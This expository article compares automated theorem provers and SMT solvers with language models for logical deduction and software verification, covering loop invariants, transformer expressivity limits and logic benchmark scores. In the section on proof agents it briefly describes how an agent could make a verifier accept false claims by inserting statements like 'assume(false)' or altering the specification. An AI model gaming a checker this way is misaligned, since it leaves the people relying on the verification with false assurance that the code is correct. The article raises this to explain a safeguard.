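# Language models and automated theorem provers: how well each deduces, and whether learned systems can support formal verification

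## How theorem provers and language models reach a conclusion

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof by fixed logical rules, without human help. A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting what comes next, using patterns in its training data. Both can produce proofs. The comparison matters most in formal verification, where engineers prove mathematically that software meets its specification. Such a proof covers every input, not just the ones tried in a test. These proofs take a great deal of skilled labour because provers usually find only part of the argument unaided, and language models are the obvious candidates for supplying the rest.

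A prover that cannot reach its goal runs out of time or stops without a proof, while a language model nearly always returns an answer, which may be wrong even if it reads well. Most attempts to combine them let the model guess freely and use a symbolic tool to reject the bad guesses.

### Deduction, search and checking

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. Premises Γ entail a conclusion α, written Γ ⊨ α, when α is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. There are usually infinitely many such situations, so a prover can't check them one by one. It uses a calculus instead, which consists of axioms and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. When a chain of rule applications leads from Γ to α, the calculus proves α from Γ, written Γ ⊢ α.

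Soundness and completeness relate proof to entailment. A calculus is sound if Γ ⊢ α guarantees Γ ⊨ α, so that everything it proves follows from the premises. It is complete if Γ ⊨ α guarantees Γ ⊢ α, so that everything that follows from the premises has a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) ranks soundness higher because an unsound prover can draw false conclusions from true information, while an incomplete one misses some truths.

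Finding a proof takes much more work than checking one. During proof search, a prover has to choose at every step which rule to apply to which formulas, and most choices don't lead to a proof. A proof checker only tests whether each step of a finished proof follows by the rules, so its work grows roughly with the length of the proof. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a person, a prover or a language model's guess, so it can be reasonable to let an unreliable source write proofs.

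### Provers, solvers, proof assistants and hammers

Vampire is a leading prover for first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". As Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues explain in *The Vampire Diary* (2025), it negates the goal, then converts the premises and the negated goal into clauses, which are lists of simple statements joined by "or". It derives new clauses from old ones until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Reaching the empty clause shows that the premises and the negated goal cannot all be true, so the goal follows from the premises.

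The classic rule for deriving clauses is resolution, which infers "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q or r". In the encyclopedia's example, everything is P or Q, every P is R, and every Q is R. The goal is to prove that something is R. The negated goal is that nothing is R, so any chosen object a is not R.

1. P(x) or Q(x)
2. not P(x), or R(x)
3. not Q(x), or R(x)
4. not R(a)
5. not P(a), from lines 2 and 4
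6. Q(a), from lines 1 and 5
7. R(a), from lines 3 and 6
8. the empty clause, from lines 4 and 7

Line 5 shows a single resolution step. With a in place of x, line 2 reads "not P(a), or R(a)"; line 4 rules out R(a), so "not P(a)" remains. The derivation is short because somebody chose a good order for the steps. In the same encyclopedia entry, a refutation that combines clauses without any strategy takes 21 lines and derives R(a) six times. Research problems need thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps.

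Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* that a complete prover will solve any solvable problem given enough time, but that in practice the number of combinations explodes long before it finds a solution. Vampire's developers recommend running a portfolio of search strategies instead of just one, and other researchers train neural networks to guide the prover's choices.

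Program verification relies more on SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes it true. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define an SMT solver as any program that tries to determine whether formulas of some class are satisfiable in a given theory, such as the theory of integers or of arrays. In most designs, a propositional solver handles "and", "or" and "not", and assigns true or false to statements like x > 0. Theory solvers then check whether those truth values are consistent in a theory such as arithmetic.

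*Z3 Internals (Draft)*, by Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, traces this exchange inside Z3, the solver behind many verification tools, on the formula "(x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0". Suppose the propositional part sets both x > 0 and y > 0 to true. The arithmetic part reports that they conflict with x + y < 0 and returns a new clause that rules out having both. The solver keeps that clause, withdraws y > 0, and finds values that work, such as x = 1 and y = −3. To prove a statement with such a solver, a tool negates the statement, as Vampire does, and gives the negation to the solver. If no values satisfy the negation, the statement always holds. Any values that do satisfy it are a counterexample.

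Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq leave the main line of the proof to the user, who works mostly through tactics, commands that break the current goal into simpler ones. Tactics can be large, complicated programs with bugs, but a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of the proof they build. The kernel rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tactic produces, so no false theorem is accepted. The languages of these assistants can express almost any verification problem, but they require much more writing.

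A hammer automates some of that writing. It sends the assistant's current goal to several automated provers and uses their answers to rebuild a proof inside the assistant. Users don't have to trust the external provers, because a result counts only once the kernel accepts the rebuilt proof. Sledgehammer does this for Isabelle and CoqHammer for Rocq. An assistant's library holds far more facts than a prover can use at once, so the hammer first selects the premises that look relevant. Isabelle's developers built Sledgehammer in 2004. According to Blaauwbroek and colleagues, its first selector favoured facts that share symbols, especially rare ones, with the goal.

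### One loop through deductive verification

Deductive verification uses theorem provers to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. For example, a program might increase an index i from 0 to n.

```
assume n ≥ 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
assert i = n
```

The first and last lines are the specification, which states what the program may assume and what it must achieve. If the program had no loop, the proof would be mechanical. To guarantee i = n after the statement i := i + 1, a tool substitutes i + 1 for i to get the requirement i + 1 = n before the statement. Working backwards this way through a whole program yields its weakest precondition, the most permissive condition on the starting state that guarantees the result.

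The loop blocks this method, because the number of passes depends on n and no fixed number of substitutions covers every n. What helps is a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. Here i ≤ n will do. Course notes from the University of Washington build a small verifier and run it on this very loop (with x for i). As the University of Washington's *Practice* lays out the procedure, the tool first requires the invariant to hold on arrival at the loop. It then discards all information about the current value of i, and assumes only that the invariant holds. From there it either runs the body once and requires the invariant again, or leaves the loop. One invariant thus turns an unbounded number of passes into a handful of verification conditions, logical formulas whose proof shows that the program is correct:

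- On entry: if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ n.
- After each pass: if i ≤ n and i < n, then i + 1 ≤ n.
- On exit: if i ≤ n and not i < n, then i = n.

To prove the exit condition, the solver receives its negation, which combines the three statements i ≤ n, i ≥ n and i ≠ n. For integers, i ≠ n leaves two cases. If i < n, the solver's arithmetic procedure finds a conflict with i ≥ n. If i > n, it finds a conflict with i ≤ n. No values satisfy the negation, so the exit condition holds for all integers i and n.

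Without the invariant, the exit condition is reduced to "if not i < n, then i = n". The solver searches for values that satisfy its negation, i ≥ n and i ≠ n, and immediately finds i = 5 and n = 3, so verification fails.

Yet the program is correct. When n = 3, i starts at 0 and the loop stops when i reaches 3, so i is never 5. The invariant is the only information about i that the prover keeps after the loop, so without one it cannot rule out 5. A failed proof may therefore mean that the program has a bug or only that a hint is missing. The course notes contain a slightly larger example, a loop that adds up the numbers below n. When the invariant leaves out the running total, Z3 returns a counterexample in which the total for n = 6 is 16, though the program computes 15.

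An invariant can be true in every real run and still be too weak for the proof. In the University of Washington's *Theory*, a loop adds i to a total s while i counts up from 0, and the proposed invariant is s ≥ 0. This is always true when the loop runs, but it doesn't constrain i. Z3 may therefore consider a pass that begins with i = −100 and ends with s = −100, and the proof that each pass preserves the invariant fails. Adding 0 ≤ i to the invariant fixes this. Verification needs an invariant that is preserved by every pass starting from a state that satisfies it, including states that no real run reaches.

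These conditions show that the result is right if the program terminates, but they don't show that it terminates. In the same notes, the small verifier is run on a loop that never ends, followed by the assertion "false", and every condition passes. To rule out endless loops, a user supplies a quantity that is never negative while the loop runs and shrinks with every pass. For the index loop, this quantity is n − i, which the same invariant, i ≤ n, keeps from falling below zero.

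A person usually finds the invariant. Verus' *SMT solving and automation* lists inductive invariants, which Z3 "cannot in general come up with", among the reasons a true assertion may fail. Some tools can search for invariants automatically. Z3's SPACER engine looks for unknown predicates in formulas of a restricted shape, and other research tools generate candidate invariants from observed runs. The Washington notes still describe human-written invariants as the norm in the tools that engineers use.

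### What the user writes and what the solver does

Dafny, Verus, Why3 and Frama-C recur in the research on language models and verification. As in the index loop example, all four turn an annotated program into verification conditions and pass them to a solver. They differ in programming language and in how much they settle before the solver starts.

| Tool | Language of the program | The user's share | The automatic share |
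|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Its own | Specification and loop invariants; assertions and lemmas where a proof stalls | Translation into an intermediate language, Boogie; verification conditions; proof search, typically by Z3; a guess at why simple loops terminate |
| Verus | Rust | Much the same, in Rust syntax | Rust's type system settles most questions about memory; Z3 searches for proofs of the rest |
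| Why3 | Its own | Specification, invariants, assertions, lemmas | Verification conditions; several provers attempt each one, and a single success is enough |
| Frama-C | C | The same kinds of annotation, as comments in the C code | Translation of the annotated C code for Why3, which completes the verification |

An index loop looks nearly the same in the Rust verifiers Verus and Creusot. Verus' *Loops and invariants* derives idx = n from the invariant idx ≤ n and the failed loop condition. The guide to Creusot, which relies on Why3, adds the matching invariant to a loop that counts up to n. Small design choices can still make more work for the user. For example, Verus verifies each loop separately from the surrounding function to keep Z3 fast, so by default the user must repeat in the invariant any precondition that the loop depends on.

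Proof hints are assertions, lemmas and invariants that serve only to help a prover complete a proof, and verifying real code takes many of them. Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, cite a linked-list library whose verification in Frama-C took about 600 lines of annotation, nearly as many as the C code itself. They also measured how much hints help a prover. They took the example programs that come with Why3 and removed the assertions, lemmas, and explicit instructions to use a lemma. The success rate of Why3's strongest automatic tactic, which combines five provers, fell from about 99% to about 62%.

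The 99% reflects the work of both people and provers, because people had added hints to those programs until the provers succeeded. The 37-point drop is closer to the people's contribution, but still underestimates it because the kinds of hints erased did not include loop invariants.

### How a language model attempts the same task

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses all the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding program picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats the process. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities fit a vast body of text and code, and further training favours answers that people approve or that pass automatic tests. This procedure does not apply rules of inference or block invalid steps. Asked for an invariant of the index loop,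 a model may well produce i ≤ n, because loops of this shape often carry that annotation, but it may also produce i < n, which looks similar but is wrong.

With chain of thought, the model writes intermediate text before its answer. For example, it might write that the loop ends with i ≥ n, that the assertion needs i = n, and that an upper bound on i is therefore missing. Every later token depends on this text, so the answer can build on partial results that the network would otherwise have to produce in a single pass. The text resembles a proof, but no checker has examined it, and the model can continue past a gap to a confident conclusion.

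Because a language model chooses tokens partly at random, a second attempt can differ from the first, so people sample many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with p = 0.1 solves the problem 10% of the time at k = 1 and about 65% of the time at k = 10. The gain across a whole benchmark is less regular, because the model solves some problems easily and fails others no matter how many attempts are sampled.

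A high pass@k is also of little practical use unless the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A proof checker makes this possible, so if only one of ten attempts is correct, the user can find it and discard the other nine.

In a proof agent, the model proposes a proof or a hint, runs the proof tool, and uses the errors to revise its attempt rather than retrying blindly. The getting-started guide to Dafny takes a human reader through a sequence that an agent might follow on the index loop. The invariant 0 ≤ i fails because i could still exceed n. The invariant 0 ≤ i < n also fails, with an error that the loop does not maintain it, because the last pass takes i from n − 1 to n. The invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n succeeds. Each error message rules out a kind of mistake, though a solver's messages contain less information than the open goals that a proof assistant displays.

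The verifier's approval is conclusive only if the agent cannot change what has to be proved. Verification languages contain statements that turn off the proof obligation. In the overview of Verus, the line "assume(false)" makes the assertion 2 + 2 = 5 succeed. Anyone who runs a proof agent has to keep the code and the specification fixed and reject every solution that contains such a statement.

### Four jobs that share the name "reasoning"

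Reasoning involves at least four jobs: stating the problem formally, finding the key idea, filling in the routine steps, and checking the result. The index loop needed all four. Whether language models can reason, or reason as well as provers, therefore has no single answer.

Somebody had to decide that n ≥ 0 is a fair assumption and that i = n is the right goal. Provers don't help with this step, and they cannot detect when a statement fails to express what its author intended. The Dafny guide gives the example of an absolute-value function whose specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a function that returns 0 for every input satisfies it. People or language models have to translate ordinary language into logic, which is called formalisation. No proof tool can fully verify the translation, because it has to be compared with what a person had in mind.

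The key idea was the one-line invariant i ≤ n, which makes the rest mechanical. On harder programs, verification engineers spend their time finding such invariants, and this is the task they most want a model to help with.

SMT solvers excel at the routine steps of a proof, the substitutions and small pieces of arithmetic that lead from the idea to the conclusion. In *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) translated a well-known set of competition and course problems in mathematics into Dafny to test how well solvers handle such problems. One of them, from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never share a factor greater than 1. Dafny accepts it with an empty proof, whereas a specialised model writing in Lean had spelled out a series of rewriting steps. Dafny proved 38.9% of the 244 test problems with no hints. Claude Opus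 4.6, the best of eight general-purpose language models, brought the total to 62.7% at pass@4 in the results for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The solver alone therefore accounts for more than three fifths of the successes.

The last job is checking, and the value of the other work depends on it. Lean and Rocq produce a proof object that the kernel can check step by step. Dafny normally produces no such object and instead accepts a condition as proved when the solver, Z3, finds that its negation cannot be satisfied. The user therefore has to trust Z3 and the program that generated the conditions, both far larger than a kernel.

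Studies that seem to measure the same ability often test different ones. A model that writes i ≤ n and leaves the rest to Z3 has found the idea but done none of the deduction. When a model must decide unaided whether a conclusion follows from a page of premises, it has to carry out every routine step itself and gets no credit for ideas, so a good score on one task predicts little about the other.

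Learned systems can be used in two ways that are easy to confuse. A proof-writing model produces proofs or hints for a symbolic tool to check. Its mistakes waste time and computing power, but they do not let a false theorem through if the tool is sound and the theorem is stated correctly. A learned verifier is a model trained to score whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct. If it wrongly rates the invariant i < n as correct, no further check catches the error.

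Learned verifiers are useful because most arguments exist only in ordinary language, which proof checkers can't process. They can also rank a model's proof attempts so that a checker tests the most promising ones first. A low score then delays a valid proof, but the checker still decides whether to accept it.

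## What theory says about the powers and limits of each

### A complete prover has no deadline

First-order logic has proof procedures that are both sound and complete. The simplest lists every possible proof in order of length and checks each one. If the goal follows from the premises, this procedure eventually reaches a proof. If the goal doesn't follow, it can run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every first-order statement, whether it is provable. Logicians therefore call provability in first-order logic semidecidable, meaning that a program can confirm in finite time that any provable statement is provable, but can't rule out every unprovable one.

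Running a second search, for a proof of the goal's negation, doesn't guarantee an answer. Often neither the goal nor its negation follows from the premises, and then both searches may run forever. No one can calculate a safe deadline either. If a formula gave an upper limit on the length of each theorem's shortest proof, a program could check all proofs up to that length and answer "no" if none worked. Church and Turing proved that no such program can exist. So when a prover has run for an hour without finding a proof, the user can't tell from its completeness whether it will find one in the next hour.

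Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out even a complete proof procedure for statements that combine "for all" with addition and multiplication of integers. The index loop's verification conditions were easy for Z3 partly because they only compare integers and add constants, and a program can always decide statements of that kind.

### Pigeons, holes and the length of proofs

Propositional logic, which has only "and", "or" and "not", is decidable because a program can try every assignment of true and false. But n variables have 2^n assignments, so people want a shorter check. A satisfiable formula has a short certificate, which is an assignment that makes it true. In lecture notes at Oxford, Worrell asks whether a resolution proof could be an equally short certificate that a formula is unsatisfiable, but some unsatisfiable formulas have no resolution proof that short.

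The standard example is the pigeonhole principle: if n pigeons occupy n − 1 holes, some hole contains at least two. Let p(i, j) mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. The negation of the principle has one clause for each pigeon, requiring it to sit in some hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons, preventing them from sharing it. Ten pigeons and nine holes need only 90 variables and 415 clauses. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof of such a formula is not bounded by any polynomial in the formula's length.

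The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. The formula's length grows roughly as the cube of the number of pigeons, so the number of steps grows somewhat more slowly as a function of that length. This may be why Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, call Haken's bound "superpolynomial" and credit later authors with exponential ones.

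The bound applies to the shortest proof, so no search strategy can avoid it, even if a language model picks which clauses to combine. Most propositional solvers, including those inside SMT solvers, learn new clauses by what amounts to resolution, so the bound also limits them unless their developers add another kind of reasoning.

Stronger proof systems have short proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Extended resolution, which has proofs of polynomial length according to Haken's abstract, lets a proof define new variables as abbreviations. A well-known proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole, and if another pigeon was in the last hole, moves it to the hole the last pigeon left. In symbols, a new variable q(i, j) abbreviates "p(i, j), or both p(i, n − 1) and p(n, j)". The new variables describe n − 1 pigeons in n − 2 holes, still with no two sharing a hole. Repeating this eventually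 leaves two pigeons and one hole, which is a contradiction.

Each round takes a modest number of steps, but someone has to think of the definition, and a prover that may introduce any abbreviation has endless candidates to try. A good abbreviation serves much the same purpose as a loop invariant. This is a theoretical reason to expect gains from a system that guesses well, provided it can add definitions rather than only choose resolution steps.

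Haken's theorem concerns one proof system and rests on no unproved assumption. Limits on all possible algorithms are much harder to establish, and in October 2026 a widely trusted one, the exponential-time hypothesis, was disproved. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of three variables or their negations, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes OpenAI's disproof. The new algorithm's running time is dominated by 2 raised to a constant times n · log log n / √(log n).

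This is still far above any polynomial. With base-2 logarithms and the unknown constant set to 1, the fraction log log n / √(log n) equals 1 at 65,536 variables, so the formula gives no saving there over trying every assignment. The fraction falls to one half only at 2^256 variables. The disproof has no obvious use in a working solver, but it is a reason for caution about results that depend on unproved hardness assumptions, including the main limits on language models.

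### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Essentially all large language models are transformers, which are neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at once. The central operation, attention, gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions. Because the number of layers is fixed, the network goes through the same number of parallel stages before it produces a token, however long the input is.

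Theorists study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. These proofs assume the network stores its numbers with about log n bits for an input of n tokens. The proofs work by building a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joining the circuits together, using majority gates to compute the averages. If the number of bits stays constant as inputs grow, the network is weaker and can't compute majority.

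Several deductive tasks probably lie outside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives directed graph connectivity and Horn-clause satisfiability as examples. Directed graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path of arrows leads from one node to another, which is equivalent to following a chain of implications from A to Z. Horn clauses include rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and an ordinary program can quickly decide whether a set of them is satisfiable by applying the rules until nothing new follows. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) applies similar reasoning to two kinds of maths problem and concludes that a network giving the answer directly would have to be prohibitively large.

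These limits concern inputs that grow without bound, and a fixed network can handle long inputs before it reaches them. Suppose that every fact in a list implies exactly one other. In each layer, every position could look up where its successor leads, doubling the number of steps it covers. Ten such layers would cover a chain of 1,024 implications. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model with a hundred layers must fail on a chain of twenty. Researchers also study designs whose effective depth can grow, such as the looped transformers described in *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Adding blank tokens as working space increases their power further.

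The limits are also conditional, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. In principle, a one-pass transformer might still solve Horn-clause problems. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which shows that the permanent, a relative of the determinant, needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), also by Fortnow, explains that this result about algebraic circuits doesn't imply the corresponding separation for circuits of logic gates. If TC⁰ did equal P, every polynomial-time computation could be done in a constant number of parallel stages. That would be a much bigger surprise than the failure of the exponential-time hypothesis, though some people had believed that hypothesis too.

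### What written steps add

How much chain of thought adds depends on how many tokens the network may write before its answer.

| Tokens written before the answer, for input length n | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Every problem a Turing machine solves in linear time; nothing that needs much more than quadratic time |
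| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the polynomial case by simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the network writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The text therefore holds the tape's whole history, and the network doesn't have to store the tape itself. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the network adds up all the moves to get the current position, then finds the most recent step at which the head was there and reads what the machine wrote.

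The construction uses an idealised transformer. Its attention is shared equally among only the best-matching positions, a token can't attend to itself, and its normalisation is slightly generalised. Precision again grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the ordinary softmax attention of real models can also simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited steps and logarithmic precision. This removes the idealised attention, one of the less realistic assumptions, at least when the number of steps is unlimited.

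Transformers can therefore do Horn-clause reasoning with polynomially many written steps. They can't do all propositional reasoning in that many steps unless P = NP, but neither can any other polynomial-time prover. The undecidability of first-order logic limits language models and theorem provers equally. With enough written steps, some transformer could imitate the theorem prover Vampire instruction by instruction, so these theorems don't support the claim that language models are in principle incapable of deduction.

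The imitation would be too slow to be practical. Merrill and Sabharwal consider a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer likely to be intractable in practice, and a real model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. On some problems, extra attempts are also a poor substitute for a longer chain of reasoning. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes one long chain in its subtitle as worth exponentially many short ones, and uses graph connectivity as the example when discussing the one-pass limit. A high pass@k from short answers may be weak evidence of how well a model handles problems that need a long derivation.

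### What training finds

All these results concern whether suitable network weights exist, but even if they do, training may never find them. Zhang and colleagues showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), using BERT, an early transformer that classifies text in a single pass. They gave it facts, simple if-then rules and a goal, and asked whether the goal followed. They could specify weights that solved every problem of this kind, but training produced a model that was nearly perfect on new problems generated the same way as its training data and much worse on problems generated differently.

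BERT had learned statistical features, which are easily computed properties of a problem that correlate with its answer. One such feature is the number of rules. In logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable conclusions. In one of the study's datasets, well over half the goals were provable in problems with more than 40 rules, so a model could score well by counting rules. Zhang and colleagues rebalanced the data to remove this clue, but others remained. They argue that such clues arise naturally in any dataset not built adversarially to exclude them.

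The experiment is now outdated as a measure of ability. BERT was small by current standards and couldn't write intermediate steps, whereas an AI system produced the VP ≠ VNP proof, which has passed Lean's checks. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that transformers can learn step-by-step reasoning that carries over to longer problems, so training need not end in shortcuts. But the proof covers a specified task and training procedure and does not extend to commercial models in general.

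The 2022 study is still a good argument that high accuracy on familiar problems doesn't show whether a model uses a correct procedure or a shortcut. No theorem about transformers in general can establish which of the two a particular set of weights contains. The circuit bounds are worst-case results. If the conjectures hold, any given one-pass network fails on some long input, but the bounds don't show which input that is or how often users will meet one like it.

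### How errors add up over a long proof

Suppose a model gets each step of a derivation right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, all 100 steps of a proof are right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If a perfect checker tests each step and the model gets three independent tries at it, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens once in a million. The whole proof then succeeds about 99.99% of the time, even though the model is no better than before and attempts only about 101 steps on average instead of 100.

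Checking only finished proofs is much less efficient. If each complete attempt has a 37% chance of success, three attempts produce at least one success about 75% of the time. Reaching 99.99% takes 21 attempts, or 2,100 steps.

The weak point is the assumption that tries fail independently, since a model that has misread a definition will probably misread it again on the next try. The table keeps the first-try error at 1% and varies the chance that each retry fails when all earlier tries have failed.

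| Chance that a retry also fails | Chance that all 100 steps succeed within three tries |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 99.99% |
| 10% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 77.9% |
| 100% | 36.6% |

In the last row, the checker rejects invalid proofs but doesn't produce more valid ones. A proof agent can do better than blind retries if the checker's error messages change what the model tries next.

Dependence between steps can have the opposite effect. If all the errors fall in one proof out of ten, and each step in those proofs fails 10% of the time, the average error per step is still 1%, yet about 90% of unchecked proofs are entirely correct. An unaided model can therefore exceed the 37% figure. Measured accuracy at different proof lengths is a better guide than a per-step average raised to a power.

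The verifier's errors also matter. If a learned verifier accepts a tenth of the wrong steps and never rejects a right one, the 100-step proof is correct only about 90% of the time, even with three independent tries. More tries barely help, because a wrong step is not retried once the verifier accepts it.

Even a perfect checker can establish only that a step is valid, not that it leads towards the goal. A prover can derive valid but useless clauses indefinitely. The 99.99% figure therefore applies to a model that already has the right sequence of steps and occasionally makes an error. Without that sequence, a model may take many valid steps before it becomes clear that they don't lead to the goal, and it then has to go back and search, much as a prover does.

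## Tests on generated logic problems, with and without a solver

Generated logic problems are the easiest way to measure a language model's accuracy at different proof lengths. A program writes the premises and a question, and a symbolic tool supplies the correct answer. Researchers can therefore produce thousands of problems of any length without labeling them by hand, and a new problem is unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data.

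### How a program writes a logic problem

PrOntoQA, a generator from 2022, produces problems much like this one:

- Every cat is a reptile.
- No reptile is furry.
- Every cat is a pet.
- Every dog is furry.
- Max is a cat.
- True or false: Max is furry.

Max is a cat, so Max is a reptile, so Max is not furry, and the answer is "false". The premises contradict everyday knowledge by design, so a model that relies on facts about real cats gets the answer wrong. The sentences about pets and dogs are distractors that share words with the rest of the problem but aren't used in the proof.

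A solver can confirm the answer with two queries. It finds that no situation satisfies the premises and "Max is furry", but that some situation satisfies the premises and "Max is not furry", so "Max is furry" is false. If the question were whether Max is friendly, the solver would find a satisfying situation both times, and the correct answer would be "unknown". Some test sets include "unknown" as a third answer, but PrOntoQA doesn't.

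The generator controls the difficulty, partly through depth, the number of inference steps the proof needs. To add a step, it could replace "No reptile is furry" with "Every reptile is a swimmer" and "No swimmer is furry". It can also add distractors, mix "every" with "some", or write rules with several conditions and alternatives, such as "every reptile that is a pet is green or spotted".

### PrOntoQA scores from 2023 to 2025

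McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, tested three leading models from each of December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. They generated 300 PrOntoQA problems with false premises and distractors, 100 each requiring one, two and three reasoning steps. They call these "steamroller" problems and describe them as toy examples. Guessing would score about 50%, and on 300 problems a score between roughly 41% and 59% could be due to chance.

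One of the six prompts just asked the question, and two asked for step-by-step reasoning, one of them with a worked example. The other three taught strategies that theorem provers use. A bottom-up search starts from the facts and applies rules until it reaches the answer. A top-down search starts from the question and looks for rules that would answer it. The "magic set" method works top-down to find the relevant rules, then bottom-up using only those.

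| Model | Date | Accuracy on the plain question | Best accuracy with any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | December 2023 | 47% | 69% (bottom-up) |
| Gemini, first release | December 2023 | 48% | 77% (magic set) |
| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 83% | 98.7% (top-down) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | September 2024 | 73.3% | 98.3% (bottom-up) |
| Claude 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet (the paper gives both names) | September 2024 | 83% | 97.3% (bottom-up) |
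| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 93.3% | 95.3% (bottom-up) |
| DeepSeek R1 | June 2025 | 94.3% | 97% (bottom-up and top-down) |
| o3 | June 2025 | 96.7% | 100% (worked example and bottom-up) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 98.7% | 100% (bottom-up) |

GPT-4 answered the plain question in about two tokens, so it scored 83% with almost no written reasoning. This fits the theory, since the limits on one-pass computation don't rule out chains of three steps. GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens in reply to the same question. McGinness and Baumgartner attribute most of the improvement between 2023 and 2024 to chain of thought that developers had built into the models or their hidden prompts. But no 2024 model beat GPT-4's best score. The near-perfect scores came from the 2025 models, which developers had trained to reason at length before answering.

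McGinness and Baumgartner also tested whether the models followed the strategy they had been taught. For each correct answer, they checked whether the text contained the necessary facts and rules, and in what order. With the top-down prompt, which gave GPT-4 its best score, 96% of its correct answers contained every necessary step, but only 45.7% had the steps in top-down order. The 2024 models kept to the top-down order in 68% to 79% of correct answers, and DeepSeek R1 in 96.7%.

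Three small open models, with 10 to 14 billion parameters, then tried the problems with help from Z3. They only had to rewrite the English as a list of facts, rules and one query. A parser turned the list into a Z3 program, and Z3 tested both the query and its negation. Every PrOntoQA question has a definite answer, so if Z3 gave the same result for both, the translation was wrong and the model could try to repair it. With three examples in the prompt, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B reached 100% and Falcon 3 10B reached 99.7%.

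Gemma used about 42 trillion arithmetic operations per problem. DeepSeek R1 used 148 to 207 trillion, depending on the prompt, and was less accurate. Llama 3.1 405B used up to 763 trillion. Z3 took 1 to 10 milliseconds to solve each problem, so translation accounted for nearly all of the combined system's computation. The small models had an advantage in this comparison because their prompt and parser were built for exactly this kind of sentence.

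### Longer chains and complete proofs in 2026

Three-step PrOntoQA problems can no longer separate the best models. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a harder set from quantified monadic logic, in which every predicate describes a single object. It can express "x is perishable" but not "x eats y". Unlike full first-order logic, this fragment is decidable, so a program can always determine the right answer.

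The generator starts with a chain of 5, 10, 15 or 20 implications. It widens the chain by adding 5 to 20 conditions or alternatives to randomly chosen rules, then adds up to 20 distractor rules. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 turns the formulas into English about food, animals, university life or mathematics, then translates the English back into logic. A problem is kept only if Vampire reaches the intended answer from this translation. The final set has 2,880 problems, divided equally between "true", "false" and "unknown". The problems are short, averaging about 860 tokens.

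| Model | All problems | No distractors | 20 distractors | "False" problems answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.0% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.4% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2% | 97.2% | 87.9% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 90.9% | 92.4% | 89.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 80.0% | 85.9% | 76.6% | 30.0% |
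| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 76.2% | 87.7% | 66.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.5% | 76.7% | 50.4% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 60.3% | 68.1% | 54.7% | 87.7% |

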